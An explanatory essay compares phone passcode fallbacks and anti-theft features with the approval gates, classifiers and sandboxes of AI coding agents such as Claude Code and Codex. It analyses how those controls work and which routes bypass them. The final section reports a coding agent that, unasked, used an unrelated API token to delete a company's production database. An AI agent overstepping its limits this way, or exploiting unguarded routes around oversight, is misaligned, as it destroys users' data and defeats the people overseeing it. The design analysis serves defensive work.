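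In that second comparison, the sensor probably makes the phone safer overall because the owner types the code less often. Cherapau and colleagues cite a study by Harbach and colleagues in which people unlocked their phones about 50 times a day. At that rate, an owner without a sensor types the code roughly 325 times in six and a half days. An owner whose sensor works every time, and who never restarts the phone, might type it once. Real sensors sometimes fail, but a thief who wants to watch the owner type the code still has far fewer opportunities, which is presumably why a thief would take the trouble to create one.

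How much this matters depends on how often someone is watching. Aviv and colleagues cite another finding by Harbach and colleagues, that people reported an immediate high risk of shoulder surfing in only 0.3% of 1,134 sampled events. People can't report a watcher they haven't noticed, so the true figure may be higher.

Typing the code less often should also make a longer one bearable. In simulations by Markert and colleagues, 100 guesses cracked only 1.9% of a sample of alphanumeric passwords, compared with 16.2% of four-digit codes. But few people had taken advantage of this by 2020. Of the 573 participants in that study who said they mainly unlocked their phone with a fingerprint, half had a four-digit fallback code and about a quarter had a six-digit one.

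## What did thieves do with watched passcodes, and how did Apple and Google respond?

In February 2023, Joanna Stern and Nicole Nguyen of the Wall Street Journal reported that thieves were watching people type their iPhone passcodes in bars, then stealing the phones and taking over the owners' accounts. Adam Aviv, who had led the shoulder-surfing experiments, told the newspaper that it had been "only a matter of time", according to George Washington University's *iPhone Passcodes Become an Opening to Steal One's Digital Life* (2023).

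The thieves needed little technical skill. One of them later told Stern from prison that he would chat to drunk people and copy their passcodes. Notopoulos writes in *An iPhone Thief Stole Up to $2 Million* that he and his crew took up to $2 million. Other thieves used violence, according to TidBITS's summary of the Journal's reporting. An article from the State Bar of Michigan describes teams who used pretexts to get owners to type the code, which is the forced fallback that the 2019 poster had warned about.

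### From the passcode to the account

The passcode gave a thief much more than the contents of the phone. Tsai (2023), in *Changing Apple ID Password Using Only a Device and Passcode*, quotes the Journal's report at length, and Kelly (2023), in *How to protect yourself from iPhone thieves locking you out*, describes the later steps. The thefts typically went like this:

1. The passcode unlocked the phone and the passwords saved on it, which often opened the owner's banking apps.
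2. The passcode also let the thief set a new password for the owner's Apple account, without knowing the old one. The owner could then no longer reach anything stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage.
3. With control of the account, the thief turned off Find My, the service that the owner would have used to locate the phone.
4. Some thieves then set a new recovery key, a 28-digit code that Apple requires before it will help someone back into an account.

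The first step is what anyone would expect a passcode to do. In the other three, the thief used it to change the locks.

Apple had allowed the password reset since 2017 to help customers who forget their account password. Tsai thought few people had realised that it worked even if the owner had never saved that password on the phone. Apple had recently let customers strengthen their account protection with hardware security keys, small devices that they plug in to prove who they are. In the Journal's tests, someone with the phone and its passcode could still change the password and remove the keys.

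An account that requires both a password and a trusted device is normally hard to steal, because a remote attacker who learns the password doesn't have the device. But the stolen iPhone was a trusted device, and its passcode was enough to reset the account password. Both checks therefore depended on the same short passcode, which the owner typed in public.

One victim lost about $10,000 from her bank account and access to her Apple account, according to AppleInsider's *If both your iPhone and passcode get stolen, you're in deep trouble*. The Journal's second report, in April 2023, described how thieves stole Greg Frasca's iPhone in a Chicago bar, changed his Apple account password and set a recovery key. He had been locked out since October, and the account held his only copies of eight years of photos of his daughters. He offered to fly from Florida to Apple's headquarters to prove his identity,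 or to pay $10,000.

It isn't clear whether Apple could have let him back in. Tsai's *iPhone Thieves Locking Users Out of Their Apple Accounts* (2023) argues that Apple was able to restore such accounts but had a policy of not accepting other proof of identity. It mentions a customer who recovered an account after answering some questions. But the technology writer Adam Engst believed that the recovery key encrypts the data, so Apple could not read it. Tsai thought Apple's documentation didn't settle the matter.

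Apple offers the recovery key to make accounts harder to steal by removing the usual ways of getting back in. But a thief who had the passcode could set a new key, and the owner could then no longer use those ways to recover the account. Removing a fallback is therefore dangerous if an attacker can take control of the gate that remains.

Apple told Kelly that it took all such attacks seriously, "no matter how rare", and was investigating further protections. It advised people to use Face ID or Touch ID in public. Many owners tried Screen Time, a parental control that can require a separate code to change the account. But some of Tsai's readers reported that someone with the phone's passcode could get around this code.

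### What Stolen Device Protection changes

Apple's main response was Stolen Device Protection, which it released in January 2024 with iOS 17.3. The feature applies when the iPhone is away from familiar places such as home and work. It sorts actions into levels, which Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* lists in detail.

| Action, away from familiar places | What the person must do |
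|---|---|
| Unlock the phone; pay with Apple Pay | Use a finger or face, or type the passcode |
| Use saved passwords, passkeys or payment cards; open a locked app; erase the phone; turn off Lost Mode; use the phone to set up a new one | Use a finger or face |
| Change the Apple account password, recovery key or trusted devices; change the passcode; add or remove a finger or face; enrol the phone in device management; turn off Stolen Device Protection | Use a finger or face, wait an hour, then use it again |

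The middle row removes the fallback, and the bottom row mainly stops a thief from restoring it. If the passcode still allowed someone to add a finger, a thief could get past the middle row just as they could get past `biometryAny`. If the passcode could turn off the feature, the thief would do that first.

Changing the passcode is slightly different, because the thief already knows it. A new passcode would lock the owner out of the phone if they got it back, and only the thief could then use the fallback wherever it still worked.

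The hour gives the owner time to put the phone in Lost Mode, which locks it remotely and suspends its payment cards. Apple (2025) explains that the owner can do this from any web browser with only the account password, even if the lost phone is the device that normally receives login codes. The thief can't turn Lost Mode off with the passcode. Apple also points out that the owner has longer than an hour, since a thief who can't pass the scans will never complete the change.

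The wait adds little to the scans' protection against that thief. It matters more if someone can pass the first scan, for example by forcing the owner to look at the phone. The thief would then have to keep both the phone and its owner for an hour, or find the owner again. A delay could similarly protect against hasty approval of an AI agent's action.

Apple also restricted some of the ways a thief could avoid the phone's prompts by changing these security settings elsewhere. While the feature is on, nobody can change them through Apple's account website, and someone who tries on a new device may have to wait. The owner can't turn off Find My either.

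For two years, Stolen Device Protection covered only people who had found it and turned it on. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* reported the new default in February 2026, while the update was still in testing. *Apple and London's Metropolitan Police have a new plan* (Truder, 2026) reports that Apple had switched the feature on for users by June. The "All" in the MacRumors headline is probably too strong, because the feature needs a passcode, an enrolled finger or face, Find My, location history and two-factor authentication on the Apple account. An owner who has never set up Face ID or Touch ID still has only the passcode.

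### Identity Check on Android

The Journal had found a similar weakness in Android, although law-enforcement officials told it that thieves preferred iPhones because they resell for more. Google responded with Identity Check, which arrived in early 2025 on Pixel phones and then on Samsung phones with One UI 7. Outside places the owner has marked as trusted, the phone requires a biometric to change the PIN, change the enrolled biometrics, disable theft protection or use passkeys, according to Google's *Android enhances theft protection with Identity Check and expanded features*.

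These are largely the actions that Apple protects, and for the same reason. Google's announcement doesn't mention an equivalent of the one-hour delay.

At first, many apps could still accept the screen-lock code when Identity Check was on. Android apps usually check the user through a standard window called the biometric prompt. The developer chooses which biometrics to accept, how secure they must be and whether the screen-lock code is also accepted. Android Authority's *Google is expanding a key anti-theft feature* (2025) describes an update that overrides the last choice. When Identity Check is on and the phone is outside a trusted place, the system now refuses the screen-lock code in any app that uses the prompt.

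Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues (2026) report in *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* that Google completed this extension during 2025, and that it now covers banking apps and Google's password manager. They also announced longer lockouts after wrong guesses at the screen lock. Repeating the same wrong guess no longer counts towards the limit, so a child who keeps pressing the same digits is less likely to lock the owner out.

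Identity Check was still optional when Android Authority described it. In January 2026, Google turned on two theft protections by default for new phones in Brazil, but not Identity Check. Judging by how long Apple's Stolen Device Protection stayed optional, many Android owners have probably never turned on Identity Check.

### Why the fix had to come from the system

Some apps already guarded against newly added faces in 2023, but owners could hardly be expected to know which ones. Tsai found that someone with only the passcode could add a second face to Face ID. One of his correspondents reported that the password manager 1Password detected the new face and required its own password before accepting Face ID again. Bank of America's app did the same for Tsai, but another password manager, PasswordWallet, unlocked for the new face right away. A reader who tried 1Password on an iPad with Touch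 ID said that it accepted a newly added finger.

A change to the operating system protects people even when the developers of their apps never thought about the problem. It can also use location, which a bank's app could do only by asking to track its customers. Most importantly, the worst of the damage in 2023 happened in Apple's own settings, where no bank's app could have stopped a thief from changing the Apple account password or setting a recovery key.

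Google went further than Apple with other companies' apps, since Identity Check automatically overrides the developer's choice. An iPhone owner can get a similar result, but has to lock each app individually. Apple's *Use locked apps with Stolen Device Protection* explains that a locked app normally opens with the passcode too, but requires a fingerprint or face scan when the phone is away from familiar places.

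Neither system can fix an app's own weak login. If a banking app has its own screen for a four-digit PIN, that screen doesn't use Android's biometric prompt, so Identity Check can't override it.

### What the passcode still opens

Stolen Device Protection leaves the passcode fully effective in familiar places unless the owner changes a setting. This suits the thefts the Journal described, which happened in bars and among strangers. But sharing a passcode is common, and a partner, flatmate or colleague who knows it can still use it in a familiar place, such as the owner's home, to change the account password.

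Apple's familiar places also include "certain other locations" where the owner regularly uses the phone. The phone picks these automatically, so they could include a bar that the owner visits every week. Google avoids this by having owners choose their trusted places. iPhone owners can avoid it by choosing the "Always" setting, which applies the extra checks everywhere.

Even away from home, a thief with the passcode can unlock the phone and buy things with Apple Pay. Apple doesn't explain this exception. One likely reason is that a person whose face or finger won't scan may urgently need to pay for a taxi or a meal, and a bank can often reverse a fraudulent purchase but can't restore a lost photo library.

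The thief can also read anything in apps the owner hasn't locked. In the Journal's tests, searching an iPhone's photos for "SSN" (Social Security number) immediately turned up a picture of a tax form with the number on it. Access to email may be worse, because many services send login codes and password resets there. Apple uses Mail as its example of an app worth locking.

Google may add an exception of its own. In August 2025, Android Authority reported that Google planned to let a connected smartwatch replace the biometric check. This would help an owner wearing gloves. A thief who ran off with the phone would presumably soon be out of the watch's range, but one who stayed near the owner might remain within it.

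### The case for keeping a fallback

These protections cause problems for owners when their own finger or face doesn't work. The security writer Bruce Schneier commented in *New iPhone Security Features to Protect Stolen Devices* (Schneier, 2023) that Apple's design "seems well thought out", but several of his readers were less happy. One said that Touch ID often failed after gardening or DIY, and that an eye infection could defeat Face ID. The same reader added that people are most likely to get into trouble while travelling, when they have no familiar place nearby.

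Apple's rules are harsh on an owner whose sensor has broken. Away from home, the owner can unlock the phone and pay for things, but can't use saved passwords or transfer everything to a new phone. Turning off the protection isn't possible there because it takes two scans. Going home solves the problem for most people, but not for an owner who chose "Always", and Apple's page describes no other way to turn off the protection on the phone.

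The delay also causes trouble for people with working sensors. When MacRumors reported the new default, the top-voted commenter predicted "a disaster" for repairs and trade-ins, where a customer may have to wait an hour in the shop. Another reader had been stuck for a long time while upgrading the family's phones. Others replied that anyone can turn the feature off. Apple advises doing so before selling a phone or trading it in, and owners who remember to do it at home avoid the wait.

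Another objection is that a biometric is easier to take by force than a passcode. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that a kidnapper or police officer can hold a phone up to its owner's face, whereas the owner can at least refuse to reveal a code. The hour's delay helps against this only for the actions in the bottom row of the table, and a single forced scan still opens the saved passwords.

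This reader suggested a separate passphrase for sensitive actions instead. That would fit the NIST rule that people must always have a non-biometric alternative, and a thief in a bar would rarely see anyone type it. But people forget passwords they rarely use, and Apple introduced the account reset because so many customers forgot theirs. Apple would also need a way to recover a forgotten passphrase, which could become the next weak point.

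Apple kept the passcode as a fallback but restricted where it works. Most owners whose finger or face won't scan have to go home to use it. Without that limit, a victim like Frasca could lose an account for good. The restriction seems reasonable for changing a password or a recovery key, but it is harder to defend when a traveller needs a saved password to reach a plane ticket. There are also many more people with wet or worn fingers than victims of this kind of theft, which Apple calls "much more rare" than ordinary phone theft. Nobody seems to have published figures that would allow a proper comparison.

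### Did thefts or losses fall?

Phone theft has fallen in London, but it is unclear how much of the fall is due to Stolen Device Protection. Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies there in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, a fall of about 12%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). They recorded 39,793 from January to August 2026, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

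The decline began before Apple changed the default. Police had also stepped up their efforts, using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition, and TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* cautions that the fall won't be due to Apple alone. In September, police credited a dedicated task force with the decline, according to CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers*.

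Apple made another change in 2026 that may have reduced thefts. 9to5Mac reports that Apple used police data to block illicit software that criminals had been using to wipe stolen iPhones before selling them abroad as new. This made a stolen phone less valuable even to a thief who had no interest in the owner's passcode or bank account.

The London figures count stolen phones, so they would be a poor measure of Stolen Device Protection even without these other changes. A thief who snatches a phone usually can't tell whether the feature is on, so the feature could prevent many account takeovers without preventing any thefts. The new default may eventually persuade some thieves that watching for passcodes isn't worth the effort. To measure the feature's effect, we would need to know how many owners lost money or their accounts to someone who had learned their passcode, before and after the change.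 No such figures seem to be public for iPhones or Android phones.

The Metropolitan Police say early data indicate that, as phones have become more secure, criminals are increasingly contacting theft victims on their other devices to get the passwords that would unlock the stolen phones. The criminals pose as trusted organisations, and some use threats.

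## What does an approval gate for an AI agent check?

Stolen Device Protection sorts a phone's actions into levels and requires more proof for those whose damage would be harder to undo. The makers of AI agents sort actions in a similar way. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, usually works on the developer's own computer, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and contacts online services. Each request to do one of these things is a tool call. Many tool calls go ahead without a permission prompt, the message that asks a person to allow or refuse a call.

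### One tool call through Claude Code

When Claude Code is about to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`, it first compares the command with any rules the developer or their employer has saved. A deny rule blocks a class of tool calls, an ask rule forces an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the calls run without one. Claude Code applies them in that order and stops at the first match, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, as Anthropic explains.

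If no rule matches, the next step depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads project files freely but asks a person before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers in August, and the company has since extended it to its other plans.

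In auto mode, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. If a saved rule matches the call, the rule decides.
2. If the call only reads something, or edits a file inside the project, it goes ahead.
3. Any other call goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

Running the tests is more than a read or an edit, so without a rule, `npm test` goes to the classifier.

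Claude Code checks some actions more strictly. Edits to its own settings go to the classifier even when the file is inside the project and an allow rule covers it. Claude Code asks the person before running a command it recognises as deleting the user's home directory, and no allow rule can approve the command instead. In the terminal, it treats no response within two minutes as a refusal. It also asks the first time the agent uses its file-reading tools outside the project.

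In Manual mode, `npm test` brings up a prompt that can have four options. The first runs the command once. The second runs it and saves a rule allowing `npm test` followed by anything. That rule applies to every future session in the same code repository. The third runs the command and switches the session to auto mode, and the fourth refuses. Two of the three ways to approve the command therefore also affect later commands that the person hasn't seen.

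### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file searches. It withholds tool results, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans the results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

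The classifier doesn't get the agent's explanations either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could use them to make a persuasive excuse for an action, such as that the user had already implicitly approved it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real cases of agents overstepping when it was given the agent's explanations and the tool results as well. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it didn't have the users' requests to check them against.

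The combination that Anthropic chose deprives the classifier of some useful information. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Claude Code supplies some of the missing information itself. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

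The classifier also has to determine how much the user's words authorise. For example, a force-push overwrites a shared copy of a project's history, so it is blocked by default. Anthropic says that "you can force-push" isn't enough to unblock it. The user also has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action.

A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but Claude Code doesn't save it as a rule. When a session gets long, the software condenses the earlier conversation, and the prohibition can disappear with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must always apply.

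### Codex starts from a boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and can't reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a second layer, the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to stop and ask. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the sandbox without asking, but needs approval to go beyond it.

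OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, lists three modes. Under "Ask for approval", which OpenAI suggests for most tasks, a person answers each request to leave the sandbox. "Approve for me", also known as Auto-review, sends eligible requests to a second agent, but the sandbox's limits stay the same. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

A user can also have Codex send some kinds of request to a person and reject the rest automatically, or turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Codex once had an `untrusted` policy that required approval for any command outside a known-safe set, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI removed it in August, according to *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026). A cautious user can still make the sandbox read-only, so that edits need approval.

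The second agent sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists its inputs as the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request. Codex withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. This reviewer could check where job 123 came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic's tests favoured withholding that text, though the result may not apply to a different reviewer.

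*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed in the sandbox and had no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The sandbox limited the harm that the unreviewed actions could do elsewhere, but they could still have damaged the project itself.

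Anthropic accepts a similar risk when it lets edits inside the project through. It reasons that developers can inspect these edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This doesn't help in folders without version control, where Codex recommends read-only mode.

### Three questions behind one prompt

A "yes" to a prompt may leave three questions open: whether the right person answered, whether that person approved this exact action, and whether every route to the action passes through the prompt.

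The first question is whether the gate authenticates the person approving. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a classic tutorial on computer security, distinguishes authentication, which verifies a person's identity, from authorisation, which grants access. Touch ID mainly authenticates. Claude Code's permission prompt barely does, because it accepts a key press from anyone at the keyboard and relies on the computer's login to keep strangers out.

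The second question is about binding, which means tying an approval to one action so that it can't be used for another. A single "yes" to a command on the screen comes close to this. Codex has a similarly narrow approval for actions that Auto-review has refused. The user can select one and allow one retry, which goes back to the reviewer and may be refused again.

Binding is weaker when the visible text doesn't determine what will happen. `npm test` runs whatever tests the project contains, and the agent may have edited them since the person last approved the command. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, and doesn't review each call separately. A yes-or-no Touch ID prompt has a related gap, because nothing ties the answer to what the app does next.

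The third question is about coverage, the share of routes to an action that pass through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation calls for full coverage: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. A developer can easily confirm that a prompt appears when it should, but showing that no other route exists is much harder because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, it requires anticipating every possible threat.

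Failures of coverage are common enough to have an entry, *CWE-288*, in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. The entry describes a product that requires authentication but has another path or channel that doesn't. In one example, a program locked people out of its graphical interface after too many wrong passwords, but they could keep guessing through its API, the interface meant for other programs. MITRE recommends sending all access through "a single choke point" and checking permission every time.

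The passcode route behind Touch ID still requires authentication, so it isn't strictly a case of CWE-288. An agent's unreviewed route is a closer match, although it lacks an approval rather than a login. Stronger authentication wouldn't close that route, because a developer could answer every permission prompt with a fingerprint and still lose files to a command that never produced a prompt.

### Five kinds of weaker route

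Weaker routes can arise at the prompt itself or somewhere else entirely. All five kinds below have a counterpart on the phone.

| Weaker route | On a phone |
|---|---|
| A substitute proof at the same prompt | Someone types the passcode instead of touching the sensor |
| Another door to the same action | Someone changes the account's security settings on Apple's website, which Stolen Device Protection prevents |
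| A standing permission | An app counts a recent Touch ID unlock as the check, for up to five minutes |
| A change to the gate's own settings | Someone uses the passcode to enrol a new finger |
| A gate that cannot run | The sensor is broken, so the phone asks for the passcode |

At an agent's permission prompt, the substitute for a person's approval is usually software. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of a person, and developers can install small programs called hooks that approve some calls automatically. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did, so a substitute isn't necessarily weaker.

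Both companies still reserve some decisions for people. The maker of an add-on tool for Claude Code can mark it as needing the user's own answer, and then neither an allow rule nor the classifier can approve it. Codex asks the user directly before it operates other apps on the computer. These prompts resemble Apple's biometrics-only policy because the developer has ruled out the usual substitute.

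When an agent can run commands, it is hard to block every way around an approval gate, because there are many ways to do the same thing. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't cut off the internet if the agent can also run commands that reach it. Rules about commands match the command's text, so they can miss the same program when the agent starts it with a differently written command. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The check on deleting the home directory covers only two commands, and others can delete the same files.

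A sandbox handles this better because it limits what a command can reach, however the agent writes it. But some actions happen on other people's computers. An API token is a stored secret that lets a program use an online service in the token owner's name. An agent that can read a token and reach the service may be able to do things there that the service's website would ask a person to confirm.

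Saved allow rules are the clearest example of standing permissions. Codex, for example, has rules that let commands with a certain beginning run outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. A saved rule carries that risk, and it also approves commands that didn't exist when it was saved.

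An allow rule for every command that starts with `python` permits almost anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes. Auto mode suspends broad rules like this one, because they would let commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules stay in effect. OpenAI also warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

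An agent that could freely change its gate's settings could give itself any permission it lacked. Codex's default sandbox therefore makes the Codex settings folder inside the project read-only. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the classifier decide whether to allow such edits, which is more flexible but depends on the classifier's judgement. Settings can also come with a project that somebody else wrote, so Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn on auto mode or skip permission checks altogether.

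When a gate can't run, it can either fail closed (refuse the action) or fail open (allow it). Claude Code refuses an action if the classifier returns no verdict. Codex does the same if its reviewer fails or times out, though it tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a third possibility, in which a person sees the normal approval prompt if the classifier in CoCo, the data company's agent, fails or times out. This fallback is much like the passcode, and it is only as good as the attention of whoever answers. If there is nobody to ask, as may happen in an unattended run, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent carry on with other work, even after repeated blocks.

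Claude Code is more lenient with the work of subagents, which are helpers that an agent delegates part of its work to. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's work at the end, but if the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the subagent's report anyway, with a note to verify the work. This is less serious than letting an unreviewed command run, because the subagent's individual actions have already been through the usual steps.

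### A thief outside and an agent inside

An approval gate for an AI agent has to separate the actions the owner wants from the ones they don't, and the same agent requests both. A phone thief has to get past the fingerprint gate to reach the owner's accounts, whereas a coding agent starts out inside the owner's session, often with the owner's files and some of their credentials, because it needs them for the job.

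An agent may take a dangerous action without ill intent. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might act dangerously. It might be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or misjudge how much an action will affect. An attacker's planted instructions might redirect it. It might also pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it had not seen in practice when it published the list. The company tuned its classifier mainly for overeagerness and misjudgment. In one of its examples, an agent hit a login error and began looking for other credentials instead of asking.

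A thief knows that the passcode bypasses the fingerprint check, whereas an overeager agent may find a second route simply because the first returned an error. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate reviewer.

A refusal can prompt the agent to look for another route. Both companies want the agent to keep working after a block, so they give it a reason and tell it to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution more than half the time. But the instruction only influences what the agent tries next. If an unguarded route remains, nothing else stops the agent from taking it. Both products also interrupt an attended session after repeated refusals.

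Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from mechanisms that only prevent mistakes, which they said have little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass them. An overeager agent falls somewhere between making a mistake and deliberately bypassing the gate. It can quickly try many alternatives, and one may happen to avoid the prompt even though the agent isn't attacking the gate. It therefore seems safer to design the gate as if someone were trying to get around it.

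The comparison with the passcode still holds in that strengthening the visible check does little for either gate while an easier route leads to the same result. But the earlier calculations for phones concerned a stranger's chance of passing a check, whereas an agent's unguarded route may have no check, so the main uncertainty is whether the agent will take it.

### Presence and knowledge

Software can't put a finger on a sensor, but it can type any password it can read. A gate that accepts only a matching finger therefore gives some evidence that a person was there. If the gate also accepts a passcode, a successful check may show only that a person or program knew the code.

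This matters on a Mac, where an agent may be running commands in the owner's session. In the `sudo` example, the last line accepts the account password from any person or program. The agent would first have to find the password, perhaps in a note, a script or a message from the owner. An owner who never writes it down faces much less risk, but many developers keep other secrets in files so their programs can use them.

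A key press is poor evidence that a person is present if the agent can send one too. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to the window where Claude Code itself is running. Anthropic treats sending them as an agent changing its own permissions or oversight.

A fingerprint gate protects a phone from thieves by checking whose finger is on the sensor. A gate for an AI agent may only need to check that a human finger is there, because the main worry is that the software will approve its own request. A physical button that software can't press, like the one behind Apple's "secure intent", would help with that even though anyone in the room could press it. A passcode of any length doesn't give the same assurance that a person approved the request.

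Even a genuine finger shows only that the owner is present. The owner may touch the sensor out of habit or misunderstand what the command will do. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, and such a rule introduces "an opportunity for human judgment". A permission prompt creates the same opportunity, but people don't always take it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Still, a "yes" is weak evidence that anyone read the command.

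## Have AI agents done damage by routes their approval gates did not cover?

AI agents have deleted live data without going through the check that a person would have faced on the usual route. In the best-documented case, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A production database holds the data that a business and its customers rely on, not the copies that developers use for testing.

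The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April, though some reports give the wrong day. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote on the 25th that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates it to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

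### How the agent reached the database

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. Its coding agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what the agent did:

1. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials.
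2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it looked for an API token, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request with that token. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database.

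The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, people arrived at car rental offices to collect vehicles, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, would have had to confirm the deletion and could have undone it within 48 hours. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledges that deletions through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway's customers use the API mainly for scripts and other automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer a confirmation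 prompt.

According to a reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, deletions made from the dashboard had gone through a grace period for some time, but the API operation the agent called had none. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called that operation a "legacy endpoint", meaning an older part of the API.

A phone thief turns to the passcode because the fingerprint check is in the way, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent tried the dashboard first. Software normally reaches a service like Railway through its API, so the agent's ordinary route was the unguarded one. The confirmation and the 48 hours protected customers who used the dashboard themselves, and by 2026 many of Railway's customers no longer did.

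### Whose failure was it?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He pointed out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, and that the agent's written instructions prohibited them. One instruction was never to run destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user explicitly asked. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken.

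Crane presented this reply as a confession. The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, objects that a language model can't report its reasons, and that the agent could list the rules only because they were in the text it was working from. That objection seems right, so the reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted. But it does suggest that the rules were in that text the whole time. Crane concluded that a model's written instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

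The two companies also disagreed about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that every token could do everything. Abdelwahab said Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He conceded that Railway's pages didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. The Daily WTF's writer went through Railway's token setup and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. A narrower token would have kept the agent out of the rest of the account, but any token that could change the production system's domains could also have deleted its data.

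The Daily WTF gives PocketOS a good share of the blame for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it and for having no recent backup outside Railway. It is also sceptical of Crane's demand that the API ask for confirmation. It argues that most cloud providers don't do this because anyone who calls an API with the right credentials presumably meant to.

That presumption failed here. The token showed that the request came from someone with authority over the account, but nobody at PocketOS had intended the deletion. The NIST standard for logging in treats identity and intent separately for this sort of reason, and a token stored in a file can only help establish identity.

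Cursor itself may have had another gate. The Daily WTF notes that Cursor requires approval before using outside tools unless the user has allowlisted them, and assumes that PocketOS had turned such protections off. Crane doesn't say how Cursor was set up. If Cursor did request approval, whoever answered would have seen a volume identified by a string of characters, with nothing to mark it as the production database. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

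### The recovery and the 48 hours

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered it. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch.

Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" in another location, in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Crane had believed that the ordinary backups were stored inside the volume, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. According to Abdelwahab, the API request also deleted the records of those backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. In either case, PocketOS got its data back because of the disaster backups, and no check on the agent contributed to the recovery.

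Railway then applied the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the aim was to stop an overeager agent from wiping out data "in a single round-trip".

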